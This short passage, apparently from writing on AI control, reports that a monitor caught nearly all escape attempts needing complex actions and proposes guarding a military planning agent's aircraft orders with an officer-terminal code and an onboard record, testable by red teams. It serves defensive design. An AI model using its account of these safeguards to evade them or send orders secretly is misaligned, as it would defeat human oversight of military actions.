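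The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Engineers can apply this to a planning agent by making harmful actions difficult to complete unnoticed. If an order to an aircraft needs a code from the officer's own terminal and leaves a record on the aircraft, the agent would have to defeat both safeguards to send an order secretly. A red team can test whether the agent can defeat them.
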